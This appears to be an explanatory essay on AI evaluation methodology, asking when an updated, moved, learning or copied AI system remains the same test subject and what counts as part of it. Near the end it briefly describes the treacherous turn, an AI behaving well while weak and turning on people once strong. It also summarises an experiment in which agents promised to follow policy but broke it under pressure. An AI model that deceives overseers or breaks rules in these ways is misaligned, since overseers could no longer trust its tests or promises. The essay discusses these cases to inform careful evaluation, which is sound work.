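# When a changed AI system still counts as the same test subject, and how to measure abilities that change

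## What an AI test takes as its subject

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, usually with a set of tasks and a scoring rule. The subject of the test is whatever receives the score. In psychology the subject is a person, and examiners have little trouble telling whether the same person took a test in March and April. It can be hard to tell whether software is still the same subject, because developers rewrite it, operators move it between machines, and some of it keeps learning.

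Take a company that uses an AI model to repair computer programs and tests it three times on the same 100 repair jobs, allowing half an hour for each. It runs the first test just after a software update, which rewrote the instructions and tools around the model and left the model itself alone. The model completes 60 jobs. The company then moves everything to faster computers and repeats the test. More attempts now fit into the half-hour, and the count rises to 66. After that the model works for a month and saves notes on the faults it meets, and on the third test it completes 75. (These numbers are imaginary.)

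What the three scores describe depends on what counts as the subject. If the subject is the model, one subject took the test three times, and its score changed by 15 jobs for reasons outside the model. If the subject is everything that was running, there were three subjects with one score each, and none of them improved. The company's staff would probably say that "the assistant" got better, which assumes one subject that changed. These are all reasonable readings, but they support different conclusions. A customer who rents the whole system, notes included, can expect a score of about 75. That figure doesn't apply to a customer who builds another product around the same model, because that customer gets neither the tools nor the notes.

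### The parts of a system

Most AI systems tested today are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds to an input. The weights don't change in ordinary use, and a model on its own retains nothing between requests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such "stateless" models with agents, which keep information as they go, use tools and work in repeated loops.

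A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the code that turns a model into an agent by supplying tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test in which AI agents build climate models, describes it as the layer of software that lets a model open files, run programs and keep track of what it is doing. The test compares complete systems, on the grounds that the scaffold shapes how a model behaves over a long run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses the word "system" for the model and scaffold together. Its experiments showed that a different scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the system has not changed.

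State is whatever a system carries over from one task to the next. In the example, it is the month of notes. In systems that keep training during use, it can also include altered weights. A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment, from which an operator can restart it. If the company had saved only the weights, without the notes, it could not restore the assistant that scored 75.

Finally, the configuration is the full set of choices under which a system runs: weights, scaffold, settings, hardware, and the budget of time and computing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* counts gpt-5-high and gpt-5-minimal as two distinct models, even though their names differ only in a seemingly minor setting, how much the model reasons before it answers.

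Experiments can measure how much the configuration matters. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a study in which a coding agent had to find a published specialist model and operate it correctly for each of four scientific tasks. The researchers tested every combination of changes to the information the agent received about the task, its reasoning, its checking of its own work, its time budget and the language model inside it. Information about the task had the largest effect, ahead of the time budget and the size of the model. Attributing such a score to the model alone therefore gives it credit for much that came from the user's instructions.

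The same study also repeated runs without changing anything. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, and it took about five runs to compare configurations reliably. Two scores can therefore differ by chance, even when the subject is the same by every definition.

An agent may also contain more than one model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that Codex CLI sends its work to four models, while mini-swe-agent uses one. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can switch models between attempts, so a single test run may involve several. The survey also points out that an agent which writes 40 mediocre repairs and picks the best may beat an agent whose individual repairs are stronger, in which case the winning score reflects the selection procedure as much as any model.

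### Performance, ability and potential ability

Performance is what a system scored on given tasks under given conditions. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the score of a system π on a task μ as R(π, μ). Systems and measurements both vary by chance, so the usual quantity of interest is the expected score, written E, which is the average over many runs. Taking a set of tasks M, in which each task turns up with probability p(μ), the average performance is

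Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

If half the repair jobs are easy and the system completes them 90% of the time, and half are hard and it completes them 30% of the time, Φ is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6. This calculation assumes that π stands for the same thing in every run. That holds for a program that retains nothing, so a tester can run it five times and take the average. But if a program saves notes, it is slightly different by the second run unless the tester restores a snapshot first, so the question of whether it is still the same system arises before anyone has updated it.

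Ability is what a system can do across a class of tasks, and nobody observes it directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, object to presenting test results as measurements of capability. They argue that a score is evidence, and that treating it as evidence presupposes some theory of what being capable at the task means. Psychologists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this distinction from Noam Chomsky's 1965 work and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

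In that case, the model fails when asked one way, but a new system passes when it puts a scaffold around the same weights to read off the probabilities. Whether the ability was present in the first test depends on whether the claim was about the weights or about the model as the tester first ran it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This helps to distinguish lacking an ability from failing to show it on a given occasion, but someone still has to specify what "it" refers to.

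A potential ability is one that a system does not yet have but could acquire. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, describe it by how quickly a system would acquire the ability and how likely it is to do so. Two assistants that both complete 60 jobs today perform equally well, and may have equal ability, but one may learn far more from a month of work.

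### Program, hardware and learning

The three tests in the example involve three kinds of change. In a program change, someone alters the system from outside by giving it new weights, a new scaffold or new settings. In a hardware change, the same program runs on a different machine. In learning, the system's own activity alters its state.

Program change and learning are easy to confuse because both can alter the weights, but they differ in where the alteration comes from. Some cases are mixed. If the developer collects the month of notes, trains the model on them and ships the result as an update, the update draws on the system's own experience, but the developer chose what to keep from it. It seems better to record both facts than to classify the case as only program change or only learning.

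An update or a move to other machines usually happens between tests, and a careful evaluator can forbid it during one, but learning can happen in the middle of a test. An assistant that takes notes starts job 50 with its notes from the previous 49, so even the first score of 60 may average the results of a weaker system at the start and a stronger one at the end.

### Why examiners of humans can usually leave the question aside

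A person has one body, which an examiner can follow from one test to the next. Nobody can copy that body, and it changes little in the hour or two that a test takes. Psychologists therefore rarely need a rule for deciding whether two tests had the same examinee.

People also change, and human testing has ways of dealing with it. The intelligence quotient got its name from a calculation that took the subject's age into account; for adults, the score now gives a position relative to the adult population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Publishers keep professional tests secret so that people can't practise on them. Age norms and secrecy deal with growth and practice, but they assume that the subject's identity is already known and don't help determine it.

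Software lacks nearly all of this. An operator can copy it. If two assistants start from one snapshot, and one spends a month using accounting programs while the other spends it playing games, they end up with different abilities but an equal claim to the old score. A developer can edit the software overnight, and the edit can affect any task. An operator can pause it for a year, during which it gains no experience, so the date of a test is a poor guide to how far the subject has developed. It can move to another machine in the middle of a task. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes a science of measuring artificial agents, notes that they evolve faster than human populations and go into high-stakes use before that science has matured.

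Software testers have one advantage over psychologists, which is that they can reset their subject. By restoring a snapshot, a tester can give the same system the same test five times with no practice effect. But the resulting score describes the snapshot, and if the system in daily use keeps its notes, it will have changed since the snapshot was taken.

### Universal psychometrics and the evaluable subject

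Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities and traits. In *Universal psychometrics* (2014), Hernández Orallo, Dowe and Hernández Lloreda set out to extend it to the "machine kingdom", their term for any cognitive system, individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. One of the concepts they wanted to define mathematically was the "evaluable subject", meaning anything that can take a test.

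Part of the motivation was that human tests are unreliable when the subject is not human. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, within the normal human range. It recognised kinds of question that its writers had seen beforehand, and they were clear that it was not intelligent. An IQ of 96 supports many conclusions about a person but almost none about that program. Hernández-Orallo argues more generally that human testing works because it is highly specialised for humans. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly predicts that experiments from cognitive science will fail if researchers apply simple adaptations of them directly to AI.

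In his summary of universal psychometrics, Hernández-Orallo defines a subject as "a physically computable (resource-bounded) interactive system". Interactive means the system takes in observations and produces actions. Computable means a computer could in principle carry out the same process, and resource-bounded means the system has limited time and memory to do so. A task is also an interactive system, with a score function added, and an interface connects it to the subject. The definition of a subject doesn't mention bodies, brains or species, so it includes a model with its scaffold, a swarm, and a person with pen and paper.

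One test can serve such different subjects largely because its interface can change. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence a conventional test would have missed because he could answer only slowly and through special equipment. The paper requires the task to stay exactly the same while the interface adapts to the individual, and a fair interface must neither add nor hide information about the task. Researchers tested this approach by giving identical exercises to humans and simple learning programs through different interfaces. The humans did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype test did not measure intelligence properly, but they thought the idea of a universal test still held.

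Defining what can be a subject doesn't settle when two subjects are the same, and the definition is clearer for some of the three changes than for others. A rewritten program looks like a different interactive system. A program that learns can remain the same system, since its responses may depend on everything it has received so far. Faster hardware is a doubtful case, because the definition includes limits on time and memory, and faster hardware loosens the time limit. Others would judge sameness differently, for instance by the system's weights or its history.

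In chapter 12 of *The Measure of All Minds*, *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the earlier chapters "assumed that subjects are static", along with the tests designed for them. He partly defends this assumption because abilities and personality traits are meant to describe how a subject behaves in general, which is why he had left passing emotional states out of his measurements. But he calls it short-sighted to suppose that subjects never change, and the rest of the chapter covers how they develop.

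The static assumption works for a bare language model, at least until its next update, but it fits agents much less well. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests", argues that evaluators should now test the agent in its environment instead of the model alone, as they traditionally have. This is sensible advice for someone supervising an agent at work, but it makes the subject less stable because the environment can change without anyone changing the agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* treats the choice as dependent on the evaluator's purpose, which may be to learn how the complete system will perform in use or to isolate the differences that come from the underlying model. The company would need a different test for each purpose. To learn about the model, it would have to keep the tools, computers and notes the same and change only the model, which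 it did not do in any of its three runs.

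## Criteria for calling a changed system the same

The word "same" covers two relations. Two new cars of one model are the same in that they are alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. A car sold after ten years is also the same car its owner bought, although it now has rust and a different engine. Philosophers call this persistence numerical identity. The two relations are easier to confuse in software than in cars, because a program may have perfect copies and may keep its name through a nearly complete rewrite.

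A criterion of identity is a rule for deciding whether a system counts as the same subject before and after a change. In *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, Angius and Primiero list what philosophers require of such a rule. The relation it defines must be reflexive (everything is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A) and transitive (if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). It must also obey Leibniz's law, which says that whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it.

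Evaluators rely on these requirements when they reuse a score. Applying a result from version 1 to version 2, and later from version 2 to version 3, assumes transitivity. Leibniz's law is harder to satisfy because, without some allowance for time, every changed system would be a new one. A workable criterion therefore has to specify which properties count.

Writers on software and AI have proposed several. To compare them, suppose that the repair assistant from the earlier example goes through one of these changes:

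- The operator copies everything, notes included, onto a faster machine.
- The developer compresses the model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it fits on a cheaper machine and gives nearly the same answers.
- The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here a few thousand repairs.
- The operator wipes the memory, deleting the month of notes and leaving everything else alone.
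- The operator splits the assistant by copying it in the middle of its working life. One copy goes on to repair payroll software and the other computer games, and each saves its own notes.

### Same code and weights

The simplest criterion is whether the files are the same. *Towards an Ontology of Software*, by Wang, Guarino and colleagues, applies this to code, treating two pieces as identical only if they have exactly the same syntactic structure. Renaming a variable or adding a comment produces new code, even if the computer does exactly what it did before. The equivalent rule for a model is that every weight must have the same value.

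This criterion requires no judgement. A program can compute a short fingerprint from each file, and if the fingerprints match, the files are identical for practical purposes. The relation meets all the formal demands. Another laboratory can also repeat a test if it obtains the same files and runs them. The criterion suits questions about the model alone, such as whether training gave it any knowledge of a rare programming language.

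However, a score may depend on something outside those files. With the same code and weights, the company's assistant scored 66 without its notes and 75 with them. Including the notes in the comparison would fix this, but the assistant would then count as a new subject every time it wrote a note. An assistant also counts as a new subject if its developer corrects a spelling mistake in a code comment.

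### Same specification or purpose

Microsoft Word changed a great deal in its first thirty years. In a talk with the same title as the paper *Towards an Ontology of Software*, Guarino (2014) asked why people still call it the same software.

Wang and colleagues answer that a program is distinct from its code. A program exists only because somebody intended a piece of code to do a certain job inside a computer, whereas code can come about by accident, for instance when someone merges two files by mistake. The intended job is the program's specification, and the program stays the same when programmers replace the code that carries it out. The paper adds two layers. A software system has a specification for how the machine should behave externally, for example what it shows on its screen. A software product has requirements for what should happen in the world as a result.

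The layers distinguish three sizes of change. Refactoring produces new code for the same program, re-engineering produces a new program for the same system, and evolution produces a new system for the same product. Wang and colleagues propose basing version numbers on these layers, so that in version 1.2.3 the 3 would identify the code, the 2 the program's specification, and the 1 the system's specification.

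The best argument for this criterion is that it explains how a program can be faulty and then repaired. On Wang and colleagues' account, a faulty program has a job that its code fails to do, and fixing the bug improves that same program. Engineers and customers already talk this way. If a program were nothing but its code, fixing a bug would replace it with another program, and it would be hard to say what had been wrong with the old one. The criterion also explains how programs that share no lines of code can be versions of one thing. Angius and Primiero give the example of two programs, one in Pascal and one in C, that multiply the whole numbers up to n and are written from a single specification.

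It fits AI less well, because the specification of an AI product is often little more than a broad aim, such as repairing programs, and a completely different model may serve the same aim. The company could rent a rival's model, see the product's score drop from 60 to 30, and still be selling a worse version of the same product. An evaluator can therefore use a shared purpose to choose a test, but not to predict the score. The intended purpose can also change when a program is moved to another machine. Wang and colleagues count Word for Mac and Word for PC as different products because their makers intended them for different kinds of computer.

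### Same behaviour

A score summarises behaviour, so two systems that would behave identically on every task must get the same score, even if their files and origins differ. Behaviour is therefore the natural criterion for a tester, and the other criteria are useful largely as evidence about behaviour.

Computer scientists call an exact version of this idea bisimulation. It treats a system as a set of states with steps between them. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step the other can take, and they can keep matching each other from the states those steps lead to. This is a stricter requirement than being able to produce the same sequences of actions. For example, one assistant opens a job and can then either repair it or ask for help. A second assistant is randomly limited to one of those options as it opens the job. Both can produce "open, repair" and "open, ask", but they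 are not bisimilar, because once the job is open the second assistant has only one option and the first still has both.

Angius and Primiero call systems on different machines exact copies if they are bisimilar. They also define two looser relations. An inexact copy does everything the original does and possibly more. An approximate copy shares some of the original's behaviour, but each may do things the other does not. A compressed model is usually an approximate copy because it agrees with the full model on most inputs and differs on a few.

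Angius and Primiero explain in *Copying safety and liveness properties of computational artefacts* that only exact copies are certain to preserve safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually does. Even if an evaluator had established that the full model never deletes a customer's file without asking, that finding would not automatically apply to the compressed model. The paper offers algorithms for checking whether a looser copy has kept such a property, but they require an explicit description of the system's states and steps, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model.

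Without such a description, the evaluator has to rely on observation, and Angius and Primiero point out that no finite period of matching behaviour proves two systems identical. AI systems also vary from run to run. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They describe an agent as a model, an external state (a persona, memories and standing rules) and a way of interacting with it. They replace the model, keep the rest, and count a change in behaviour as "identity drift" only if it is larger than the change they see when the same model starts a new session.

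The agents played office assistants under pressure to break a rule, in 12 regulated fields. Every agent had the same persona and the same three memories of having resisted such pressure. Over 5,760 runs with three models, some replacements produced significant drift and others produced none. The external state greatly improved compliance on one model and made almost no difference on the other two. When asked beforehand, every model promised to follow the policy, but their decisions under pressure differed, so an evaluator who checked sameness by interviewing the agents would have missed the drift.

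### Same running system, with its hardware and resources

A system can do repairs only when it runs on hardware, but the criteria so far treat hardware as a detail, or at most as part of the purpose. Customers get a system running on particular hardware for a limited time, and the company's assistant went from 60 jobs to 66 only because its computers were faster. A criterion that includes resources would treat these as the scores of two different subjects.

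Even in pure computer science, whether two procedures count as the same can depend on limits on time and memory. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) considers a calculation in which the output of one program is the input of the next. One method runs the first program, stores its whole output, and then runs the second. This is quick but needs a lot of storage. The other method stores nothing and reruns the first program each time the second needs another character. This takes very little memory, but the running time can grow with the square of the input's length instead of in proportion to it. Both methods give the same answers. Blass and colleagues think that someone with strict limits on time or memory should count them as different algorithms, while someone without such limits may treat the difference as an implementation detail.

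Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue in *The problem of AI identity* that changing an AI's hardware never affects its identity, just as a person remains the same person after getting glasses or a pacemaker. That is surely right about the person, but an optician testing her eyesight will still record whether she wore glasses, because they affect the result.

This is the most demanding criterion if taken strictly, because the program, its state and its resources must all match. A system that learns becomes a new subject with every note it saves. If the rule required the same physical machine, most online services would become a new subject with every request, since they send each one to whichever computer is free. Requiring equal resources is more practical, but even then the criterion can only describe a system at one moment, not as it develops.

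### Same lineage or continuing history

The company's staff think of the assistant as the same system before and after its month of work because its later state grew out of its earlier one. Ziesche and Yampolskiy define identity in this way, adapting a theory of personal identity that goes back to John Locke. Under their definition, a present AI is identical to a past one if a state of that particular past AI caused the present AI's state through a chain of connections. The AI can learn a great deal, turn against its makers, or spend years switched off and still be the same AI.

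Any claim about learning needs a criterion for calling the changed system the same. "The assistant gained nine jobs from its month of work" makes sense only if the scores before and after that month belong to the same subject.

Causation alone, however, is too broad a criterion. If a rival company trains a new model on the assistant's answers, the assistant's earlier states help cause the new model's states, but hardly anyone would call the two one system. The causal chain is also hard to check. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest adapting the way banks identify customers, and they would require six kinds of evidence: what the AI knows, its built-in characteristics, its habits of behaviour, what it owns, where it is, and whether others vouch for it. Under a strict reading, any AI that had moved to another data centre would fail the location test, which is hard to reconcile with their own view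 of hardware.

Designers of long-lived agents have tried to settle the matter in advance, by declaring which links count. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as three things that persist: an identity record I, a private memory M, and a "body" B, which contains its code, instructions and tools. The model, the harness that runs it and the host computer are all replaceable. If v stands for the recorded version of each part, a pure move from time t to time t+1 must satisfy

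v_I(t+1) = v_I(t), v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1), v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)

The identity record and body must stay at the same version. The memory may grow, as long as the new memory continues the old one and nobody has silently reset it. A declared revision of the body creates a new version within the same lineage. Under these rules, one agent kept its identity record, memory and task history through a change of host, a change of chat service, and a replacement of OpenAI's Codex by Anthropic's Claude. Zhao and Zhao claim to have shown only continuity of the system, not sameness of behaviour. This distinction also matters in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, where behaviour sometimes changed even though the files stayed the same.

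*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for persistent identity in agents, also uses a declared contract. It measures whether an agent remains faithful to its stated properties and commitments. A comparison before and after a move would not require the agent to use the same wording or be equally capable, so an agent could keep its identity even if it became much worse at repairing programs.

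In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) builds a self-reproducing agent machine in which an individual consists of a description of the machine and a record of what has happened to it. A restart preserves both, so the individual survives. A newly built copy inherits the description but starts with an empty record, so two machines with identical descriptions are different individuals from the first entry in their records onward.

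Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, identify an artificial self by its present memories, beliefs and goals and their role in guiding its behaviour, rather than by its history. On this view, two agents that arrived at equivalent contents by different routes are the same self, and an agent that has kept its memories but stopped using them is no longer the self it was. They propose an experiment to test whether present contents drive behaviour. One agent would receive a copy of memories it had really acquired, and another would receive the same contents reworded by someone else. If present contents do drive behaviour, the two agents should make the same choices.

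Yoshizawa and Kanai have the stronger argument where measurement is concerned. Two systems that are identical now can differ in score only by chance, whatever their histories. A system's history helps explain its score and is necessary for saying that the system has improved, but it does not guarantee that an old score still holds.

### Five changes under five criteria

Each change gives the following verdicts on whether the assistant afterwards is the same as the assistant before:

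| Change | Code and weights | Specification or purpose | Behaviour | Running system | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on a faster machine | Same | Same, unless the specification names the machine | Same without a time limit, different with one | Different | Same, if the original stops |
| Compressed copy | Different | Same | Nearly the same | Different | Same, if the original stops |
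| Fine-tuned version | Different | Same, if the job is the same | Different wherever the training had an effect | Different | Same, if the original stops |
| Wiped memory | Same | Same, unless remembering is part of the job | Different wherever the notes helped | Different | Disputed |
| Split into two that learn different things | Same, if they learn only by taking notes | Same for both | Same at first, then different | Different once either learns | Each continues the original, but they are not the same as each other |

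Supporters of lineage disagree about whether the assistant with the wiped memory is still the same system. It survives under Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition, because its state before the wipe caused its state after it. A silent reset breaks continuity under Zhao and Zhao's rules. The assistant would keep its description under Xie's definition but lose the record that made it this individual. All of them agree that history matters, but they seem to disagree about whether that means a chain of causes or a store of memories.

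Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that after the split, each copy is identical to the original but the copies are not identical to each other. This is impossible if identity is symmetric and transitive. If the payroll copy is the same as the original, and the original is the same as the games copy, then the two copies must be the same too. Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention one solution, the multiple-occupancy view, which holds that two individuals shared one body from the start until the split. This view removes the contradiction, but the number of subjects in a test would then depend on whether an operator later copies the system.

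Zhao and Zhao take an administrative approach. Their procedure stops the old system from accepting further work before a move, and gives at most one system at a time the authority to continue as the agent. It treats a copy under separate management as a fork with a new identity. This works for an agent with passwords and customers, where two systems claiming to be the agent would cause trouble. An evaluator can more simply say that one system "descends from" another, rather than that they are the "same". Descent runs in one direction and may branch, so two copies can both descend from a snapshot that completed 75 jobs, and the evaluator need not decide which is the real assistant. Finding out what each copy can do now requires a new test.

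### How small changes add up

Near-sameness cannot be an identity relation, because it isn't transitive. Yet it is the criterion people most often want to use in practice, since an update that alters one answer in fifty hardly seems to deserve a new name. The compressed copy's behaviour, for example, was judged "nearly the same" as the original's.

Suppose the company counts two versions of its assistant as the same if they differ on no more than two of the 100 repair jobs. The original completes 60. Each update then makes the assistant fail one job that the original completed, and succeed at one that the original failed. Every version differs from the one before it on exactly two jobs, so every update passes. After 40 updates the assistant completes all 40 of the jobs that the original failed, and only 20 of the 60 that it completed. The two ends of the chain differ on 80 jobs out of 100.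 The score has been 60 throughout. (These numbers are invented too.)

If each step may change up to d jobs, n steps may change up to n × d jobs, limited by the total number of jobs. Angius and Primiero reach the same result formally, since their relation of approximate copying is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. They also describe a version of the problem that concerns a machine's purpose. A machine that develops one small fault still counts as the same machine, and so does a machine with one more fault than that, but eventually it fails so many of its requirements that it no longer counts as the same machine.

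Blass and colleagues found such chains in ordinary algorithms. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one element, the pivot, moving smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and then repeating this on each side. A common improvement uses the middle value of three elements as the first pivot. Nobody would call it a new algorithm if a programmer used five elements instead, or seven. But if the number grows until it covers the whole list, finding the middle value is practically as hard as sorting, and the procedure no longer looks much like quicksort. Another chain starts with a program that answers six yes-or-no questions one at a time, using each answer to choose the next. It ends with a program that looks up the answers to all 63 possible questions and then consults an enormous table. In between is a version for each number of answers looked up at the start, and each version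 seems to differ only slightly from the next.

One way to restore transitivity is to call any two systems the same if a chain of small steps connects them. But small steps connect almost any two programs, so almost nothing would count as different. Another way is to sort systems into bands, for instance by calling all versions with scores from 60 to 69 the same. But this separates a system that scores 69 from one that scores 70, and it would have missed every change in the company's 40 updates.

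The remaining repair is to compare each new version with a fixed reference version instead of its predecessor. The company's second update would then fail, since it differs from the original on four jobs. This repair is preferable to the others, although it does not produce an identity relation either, because two versions that each differ from the reference on two jobs may differ from each other on four. We can still describe a version as "within two jobs of the version tested in March", which is more informative than "the same".

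A fixed reference is harder to find for a system that rewrites itself. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) sorts such changes by depth. A system may change a local rule (such as a weight), the mechanism by which it makes changes, or the standard by which it judges whether a change was good. While only local rules change, the deeper layers can serve as the fixed reference. Once all three layers can change, none is fixed by definition, and Koch leaves open what would make two successive organisations the same system.

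### Letting the claim decide

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs are the same algorithm, but listed this among problems that were probably "pie in the sky". Blass and colleagues argue that his doubt was justified. Their best-known example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while the modern textbook version uses division and keeps the remainder. The two versions take different steps and run at different speeds, and a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only Euclid's. Most mathematicians nonetheless call both the Euclidean algorithm. That is sensible for someone proving a theorem, because the idea is what matters, but it may not be for someone programming a very simple processor. Blass and colleagues conclude that different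 purposes lead to different notions of sameness and that no single notion serves all of them.

For AI systems under test, too, the evaluator needs to ask which properties her claim depends on and whether the change affected them. If she claims that a model's training gave it knowledge of a rare programming language, she needs the same weights. If she claims that a customer will get 66 repairs, each done in half an hour, she needs the same running system. If she claims that the assistant gained nine jobs from its month of work, she needs a continuous lineage, with the computers and everything else held steady. If she claims that the product is still suitable for the work its buyer ordered, she needs the same specification and a new check of its behaviour.

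One might object that a relation that shifts with people's purposes isn't identity at all. Angius and Primiero's demands include uniqueness, which means that each kind of thing should have exactly one criterion. Wang and colleagues' scheme suggests a reply. Updating Word involves several things, including a body of code, a program and a product, and each has its own fixed conditions for continuing to exist. After the update, the code is new but the product is the same one, whatever anyone's purposes are. A speaker's purposes affect only which of these things she means by "it".

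That reply makes relativism look less alarming but doesn't refute it. Blass and colleagues held the person and the purpose constant, and the chains of small changes still appeared. The two positions lead an evaluator to much the same practice of stating what kind of thing received the score.

The verdict can also depend on where someone draws the system's boundary. In Koch's example, a training program adjusts a model's weights. If the system is the model alone, the program has modified it from outside, but if the system includes the program, the same event may count as the system modifying itself. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes the object under study and does not show that the original object had more power over itself.

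Only some criteria for sameness support a given claim, and it is risky to choose among them after seeing the result. Blass and colleagues remark that if one person invents an algorithm and another later modifies it, the inventor is more likely to say that the two are the same. Similarly, an AI vendor has a reason to call an updated system the same if the old one had an excellent score, and to call it new if the old one caused an accident. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the criterion before the test.

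### Identity for measurement, and for law and ethics

Much of the interest in AI identity is legal and ethical, and unrelated to test scores. Ziesche and Yampolskiy ask who owns an AI over time, who would be responsible for it if it became a legal person, and whose welfare would be at stake if it could suffer. Some of their conclusions rest on these concerns. For example, they hold that an AI keeps its identity while it is switched off, partly because ownership and patents would otherwise become unclear.

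Angius and Premiero (2019), in *Infringing software property rights*, distinguish what a software copy is, how to find out whether one system is a copy of another, and when a copy infringes somebody's rights. If A is an exact copy of B, then B is an exact copy of A. To decide whether a copy infringes, a court also has to know which system came first and whether the owner gave permission. An evaluator can ignore both questions, because a stolen copy with the same notes and hardware can be expected to score as well as the original.

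Wang and colleagues identify a licensed product by the commitments between a vendor and a customer. Two customers may therefore own different licensed products while running exactly the same program, and one test result covers both. Regulators also distinguish modified models from new ones, but they do so to assign duties, and a model's score may change even if regulators don't count it as new.

The number of systems to count can differ between testing and welfare. Yoshizawa and Kanai say that two copies with the same contents are one functional self, but that each copy is a separate candidate for moral concern under theories of welfare that do not require conscious experience. They acknowledge that a serious rival view makes the capacity to feel a requirement. If they are right, testing one copy may be enough to learn what both can do, but someone deciding whether it is acceptable to delete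 them has two cases to consider. Wiping a system's memory is a convenient way for a tester to get a fresh start, but Yoshizawa and Kanai say that irreversibly changing a sufficiently developed agent's memories might harm it, and they recommend making such edits reversible where possible.

The sharpest conflict comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Ziesche and Yampolskiy count the AI before and after the turn as the same AI. That is the right answer for assigning blame, since otherwise an AI or its owner could escape responsibility when the AI's behavior suddenly changed. But it would be dangerous to keep trusting a safety test from before the turn on the grounds that the AI is still the same.

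## Deciding what belongs to the subject and writing it down

Once an evaluator knows which claim she wants to support, she has to decide whether each thing that runs during the test belongs to the subject or to the test. Whatever belongs to the subject gets credit for the score. She tries to give everything else to every subject in the same form. A search tool could belong to either. If it belongs to the subject, a developer can fairly raise the score by supplying a better one. If it belongs to the test, every subject gets the same tool, and the scores apply only to systems that have it.

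People often change what they count as the subject without noticing. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes four objects in a legal example: a language model, the same model connected to a legal database, a finished application that also checks its citations, and a memo that a lawyer has reviewed. People may call any of the first three "the model". Some sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) because they drew on trusted databases. The sellers had inferred a property of the application from a property of one of its parts. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who tested tools from two of the largest sellers and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

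### What follows from counting each part in or out

The weights are nearly always part of the subject. The exception is a test of scaffolds, in which the evaluator gives every scaffold the same model. The winner is the best scaffold for that model, but perhaps not for another. Evaluators can also leave the weights out by accident when they record a score only under a product name. For example, ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, has a single row for GPT-6.2 that covers two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol. Someone who uses Sol can't tell from that row whether Sol or Astra earned the score.

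System instructions are the standing text that an operator puts before every request. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize gave all models identical instructions in its early tests on ARC-AGI-3. This prevented developers from gaining an advantage through clever wording, but a model might do badly only because the wording didn't suit it. Letting each developer write the instructions removes that problem but makes the developer's skill at writing them part of the score. Developers may also add hints about the tasks, in which case the subjects are no longer taking the same test.

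The scaffold raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it can contain a strategy as well as a few sentences of advice. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a scaffold hand-built for similar games, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize excluded such scaffolds from its official results because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. It is still right to count the scaffold as part of the subject for a buyer who will get it too, provided that the test uses the buyer's kind of work. An evaluator who excludes it has to choose one scaffold for every model, and no scaffold suits all models equally well.

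Tools can do part of the work or supply part of the answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial in which the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code. A search tool can also find answers or leak secret tasks, and ARC Prize keeps web search off in its tests to prevent such leaks.

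Memory includes what a system keeps of its own earlier steps within a task. A model retains nothing between requests, so during a long game the surrounding software has to store what the model saw and thought. If that storage is part of the test, the evaluator decides how much the subject can remember, and poor storage design may be mistaken for poor reasoning by the subject. If it is part of the subject, two subjects may differ mainly in how well their makers handle storage. Notes from earlier tasks raise further difficulties, but the evaluator must at least name the snapshot she tested.

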